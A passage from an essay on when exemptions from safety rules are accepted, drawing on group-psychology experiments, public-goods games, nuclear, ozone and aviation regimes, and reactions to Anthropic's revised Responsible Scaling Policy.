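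The public record is also incomplete, and so probably understates companies' influence. Altman's threat to leave Europe failed publicly, but when an official drops a clause before publishing a draft, outsiders may find no trace of it. The public could read OpenAI's submission to European officials only after Time obtained it. If legislatures published the changes that developers request, along with the reasons for accepting or refusing them, outsiders could judge the arguments for themselves.

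## When other parties accept an exemption

An exemption is hard to sustain unless the parties still under the rule accept it. They may keep following the rule, ask for the same exemption, or abandon the rule. Psychologists and economists have studied this choice in small groups. Older regimes for nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and aircraft show how states and companies respond.

### Why groups forgive their leaders

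Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, proposed that how far a group lets a member deviate depends on the member's "idiosyncrasy credit", meaning the good impressions other members have formed of that person. These impressions come mainly from competence at the group's task and from qualities such as status outside the group. Each breach of expectations uses up some credit, and when none is left, the group stops treating the person as a member. A high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same breach.

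Two years later, Hollander tested part of the idea on groups of engineering students who solved problems together over fifteen rounds. One member, who was secretly working for Hollander, was usually right but broke the group's agreed procedures, either from the start or only later. The groups followed his advice more readily if he had kept to the procedures at first.

In Hollander's theory, leaders earn their privileges. *A Double Standard when Group Members Behave Badly* (2013), by the psychologist Dominic Abrams and two colleagues, reports five experiments with less flattering results. In the first, 86 students named the soccer team they supported and its main rival. They then read about a close match in which a captain or an ordinary player argued furiously with the referee and behaved offensively towards opponents. The students rated from 1 to 7 how friendly, likeable, warm and approachable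 the offender was.

| Who broke the rules | Student's own team | Rival team |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 4.24 | 2.61 |
| Player | 3.00 | 2.33 |

The students judged only their own captain leniently. Deference to captains alone does not explain this, because they rated the rival captain almost as low as the rival player. Team loyalty does not fully explain it either, because it helped their own player much less.

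A leader does not need a good record to be excused. In another experiment, 75 people in India took a sham test that sorted them at random into "inductive" and "deductive" thinkers. They then watched a group solve a logic puzzle online, in which one member cheated by looking up the answer. On a scale from −50 (punish) to +50 (reward), the participants gave a cheating leader from their own category about +23 and an ordinary member who cheated about +2. They knew that the leader had been appointed at random and so had not earned any credit.

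The evidence conflicts on whether a leader's motive matters. In the fifth experiment, soccer fans favoured their own captain over a player only if the captain had broken the rules for the team's sake rather than to protect a personal bonus, and even then the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But Randsley de Moura, in *Bribery, Blackmail, and the Double Standard for Leader Transgression*, reports that people were lenient towards their own leaders whether or not the offence served the group.

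Some offences end the leniency. In *A step too far?* (2014), Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues asked 120 members of university sports clubs to judge a captain or player who shouted abuse at an opponent. The members were again lenient with their own captain, unless he told the opponent to go back to his country. In that case they rated him below a player who had said the same thing. Abrams and colleagues suggest that a racist leader brings the whole group into disrepute.

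Breaking outsiders' rules can even help a leader. In one study in *Rebels with a cause?*, people gave the most support to a potential leader who broke the wider community's norms but kept the group's own, and less to one who kept both.

A developer that exempts itself from a safety rule can expect more sympathy from its staff, customers and home government than from its rivals, especially if it says it is acting for safety or for the country. But that sympathy is poor evidence that the exemption is safe.

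### What an exempt player does to a joint effort

The soccer fans lost nothing when their captain misbehaved, but in the public-goods games that economists run, a player who refuses to contribute costs the others money. In a common version, four players each get 20 tokens and can put any number into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays each player 0.4 tokens, so the group gets back 1.6 tokens but the player who contributed it gets back only 0.4.

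Suppose the rules require everyone to contribute all 20 tokens but exempt some players.

| Exempt players | Each contributor ends with | Each exempt player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | – |
| One | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| All four | – | 20 |

With one exempt player, the other three still do better than if there were no pot and everyone kept their 20 tokens, so they could put up with the exemption. If a second player wins the same exemption, the two remaining contributors would be better off without the pot and would have good reason to revolt.

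Real players may react sooner than that. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher and two colleagues asked people how much they would give for each amount that others in their group might give. About half gave more when the others gave more, and just under a third gave nothing whatever the others did. Someone who matches the others' average would start cutting back after the first exemption, even while the pot was still worth having.

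Other experiments make some players harder to punish. In 2010 Nikos Nikiforakis and two colleagues gave some members of public-goods groups more power to punish than others. These groups cooperated about as well as groups with the same average power divided equally, although the stronger members earned more. This suggests that unequal power does not always ruin cooperation, at least when the powerful members also contribute.

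Punishment is a less reliable remedy between two parties. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) matched strong players with weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Players who cheated were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

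In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, players could also choose how much to cooperate. Weak players were less likely to punish a strong partner, while strong players mainly punished weak ones. A lack of protest may therefore be a sign of fear. A start-up that rents its computing power from Halden may say nothing about Halden's exemption because it cannot risk a quarrel.

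These results apply only loosely to firms and states. The people who judged the captains were reading about imaginary offences and could neither copy the captain nor leave the league. A ministry or company has lawyers, remembers past decisions and can often demand the same treatment. *Collective deviance* (Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues, 2021) extended the research from individual members to whole groups and found a tendency to protect one's own group when it deviates. This gives some reason to expect leniency on a larger scale, but regimes that have run for decades are better evidence.

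### Nuclear weapons for five states, and a waiver for India

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, except the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In return, the treaty commits its members, including these five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and promises the other members access to peaceful nuclear technology.

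The treaty has no deadline for disarmament. Its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave the states without nuclear weapons some leverage, but in 1995 the members agreed to extend it indefinitely.

The five have only partly kept their promise. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000, but all five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it.

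Yet those 122 states stayed in the older treaty, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Most members probably stay because the treaty also binds their neighbours. Brazil gains more from Argentina's promise not to build a bomb than it loses from France's exemption. Other members rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, so they benefit from the exemption.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After it tested a nuclear device in 1974, countries that export nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group later agreed that, except for the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, it would supply only states that let inspectors into all their nuclear facilities. In September 2008 its 45 members waived the inspection condition for India by consensus, after strong American pressure.

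India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear weapons testing. It kept its weapons, and the waiver has no end date.

The waiver has lasted, but Pakistan, India's main rival, wanted the same treatment and did not get it. China later built two more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement from before it joined the suppliers' group covered them. Pakistan has also blocked talks on a treaty to stop the production of material for nuclear bombs, citing the waiver as one reason. The exporters could grant India the waiver because it directly threatened few of them, whereas Pakistan shares a border with India.

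### One chemical with two kinds of exemption

Methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill soil pests, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol therefore required developed countries to stop producing and importing it by 2005, with some exemptions. The treaty's members had agreed on criteria for exempting "critical uses" in 1997. A government must show that losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market and that no technically and economically feasible alternative exists. It must also show that users are limiting emissions and that someone is working on alternatives.

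A committee of experts reviews each request, and the treaty's members decide together, usually for one year at a time. The system nearly failed at the start, when the United States asked for so much that the members could not agree in 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March. They eventually allowed the country about 9,500 tonnes for 2005, roughly 37% of what it had used in 1991.

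By 2016 the American exemption had shrunk to about 235 tonnes, mostly for strawberries, and then it ended. Applicants had to prove every year that they still had no alternative, which became harder as alternatives improved. Other countries could tolerate the large 2005 exemption more easily because it gave the United States no claim to the same amount in later years.

The treaty's phase-out does not cover the same chemical when exporters use it to keep pests out of shipped goods. This exclusion requires no yearly application and has no end date. The excluded use still accounts for roughly 10,000 tonnes a year, and the total has not fallen much. The comparison is imperfect, because importing countries often require the treatment and alternatives can be harder to find. Even so, a scope exclusion gives users much less reason to look for alternatives than a waiver they must keep renewing.

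### Boeing's request for the 737 MAX 7

Anyone may ask the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for an exemption from its safety rules. Applicants must explain why the exemption would be in the public interest and show either that it would not reduce safety or that they can provide an equal level of safety in another way. The FAA usually publishes a summary of the request and invites comments before it decides.

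In late 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for the 737 MAX 7, a new version of its best-selling aircraft. If pilots left the engine's de-icing system on for more than about five minutes in dry air, the structure around the engine inlet could overheat and break apart, and the debris could hit the aircraft. Boeing wanted until the end of May 2026 to design a repair. Until then, pilots would have to limit their use of the system.

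Two larger versions of the 737 MAX were already flying with the same flaw and the same instructions to pilots. Boeing's case therefore resembled the argument from marginal risk, except that Boeing itself had built the planes already in service.

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, urged the FAA to refuse the exemption, and Boeing withdrew its request on 29 January.

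The panel that blew out had nothing to do with de-icing. Hollander's theory explains the withdrawal better than the engineering does, since Boeing had little credit left after two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. But the public's reaction was also partly fair, because the proposed safeguard depended on pilots remembering a time limit, and the blowout was new evidence of poor quality control at the company that vouched for it.

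Boeing had more success in December 2022, when Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from a deadline for modern cockpit warning systems. In return, Boeing had to add other safety improvements to the entire MAX fleet, so passengers on planes already in service also benefited.

### What the lasting exemptions have in common

Four conditions recur in these cases: published criteria, an outside decision-maker, an end date and something given in return.

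| Exemption | Published criteria | Who decided | End date | Given in return | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nuclear-weapon states | A test before 1967 | The states that negotiated the treaty | None | A promise to pursue disarmament | It lasted, amid growing protest |
| India's waiver | None in advance | 45 exporting states | None | Inspections and a halt to tests | It lasted, but Pakistan and China reacted |
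| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Yes | All treaty members | Usually one year | Lower emissions and work on alternatives | It shrank, and the US use ended |
| Boeing's de-icing request | Yes | The FAA | May 2026 | Limits on use and a promised repair | Boeing withdrew it |

The critical-use exemptions met all four conditions and kept the United States in the regime while it phased out the chemical. They also succeeded in that they became unnecessary.

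The exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states does not fit the pattern, and it shows that an exemption can last without being fair. Some of the five wrote it for themselves, it has no end date, and the five have delivered only part of what they promised. It has still lasted more than half a century because the other members benefit from restraining one another and cannot force the five to disarm.

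Boeing's request, by contrast, met all four conditions, at least on paper, and still failed. Good procedure gives other parties a reason to accept an exemption, but they may still refuse if they distrust the applicant.

### How people received Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy never bound its rivals, so when version 3.0 dropped the implied promise to pause, they had no reason to resent still being held to it. The people with the most reason to object were those who had relied on the promise, including employees, safety researchers and policymakers.

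Anthropic did moderately well on the four conditions. It published the circumstances in which it would still delay, and it offered new disclosures in return for its greater freedom. But it decides for itself whether those circumstances have arisen, and the change has no end date.

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the details. They valued the disclosures in the Risk Reports and in a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic calls these nonbinding goals "ambitious but achievable". The two researchers note that no other frontier developer explains its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

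They would have liked firmer promises, such as a minimum budget or staff for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. They write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" without more outside review.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was much harsher. On 1 April 2026 he wrote that Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on, and had made it harder for developers and governments to trust one another. He approved of the company's openness about the change and did not think it should pause just because it had once said it would. But he argued that a good reason for breaking a promise does not excuse a company from the consequences.

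Much of the anger concerned what Anthropic's staff had said about the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, said the company and its staff had used the promises to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of the criticism. He said that many statements from 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement.

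Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change with the company's collective-action argument and denied that it was a U-turn. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be.

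Holden Karnofsky offered a more general defence, arguing that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments wisely. Mowshowitz replied that anyone who dislikes being bound can make the same argument. Karnofsky's point is a good reason to give a promise an expiry date or narrow exceptions, but a weaker reason to replace it with goals that the company may miss. Still, a promise that would force a company to do something harmful is a bad promise, and Habryka himself thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy. He disagreed with the company mainly about what it owed to people who had believed it.

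Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried about losing the old policy's thresholds, which could have given a warning when a model crossed one. Without that warning, he said, danger might rise slowly and never prompt anyone to act.

The reactions resemble Hollander's account of credit. Thezvi gave Anthropic "meaningful points" for standing up to the Pentagon, but deducted more for a pattern of reversals. Anthropic had earlier let people believe that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and then it did. He also offered the company a way to regain his trust, promising to admit publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at real cost. Later in the year, Anthropic announced that it would postpone its next training run by at least six weeks, which is a start but seems too short to meet that test.

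### Whether other developers followed

Williams and Freund, as well as thezvi, expected the change to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety. There is little evidence for this. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both added their competitor clauses by April 2025, so neither could have copied version 3.0. If they copied Anthropic at all, they more likely copied its October 2024 footnote.

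Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but only after the Hugging Face break-in, and it tightened its security at the same time. The September accord with President Trump added voluntary audits. Even if a developer did weaken its policy after February, it might have been responding to the same competition that influenced Anthropic, so the order of events alone would prove little.

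OpenAI's rewrite could be a better test. It will be the kind of imitation Williams and Freund feared if it makes safeguards more dependent on what competitors do, cites Anthropic's reasoning and offers no new disclosures in return.
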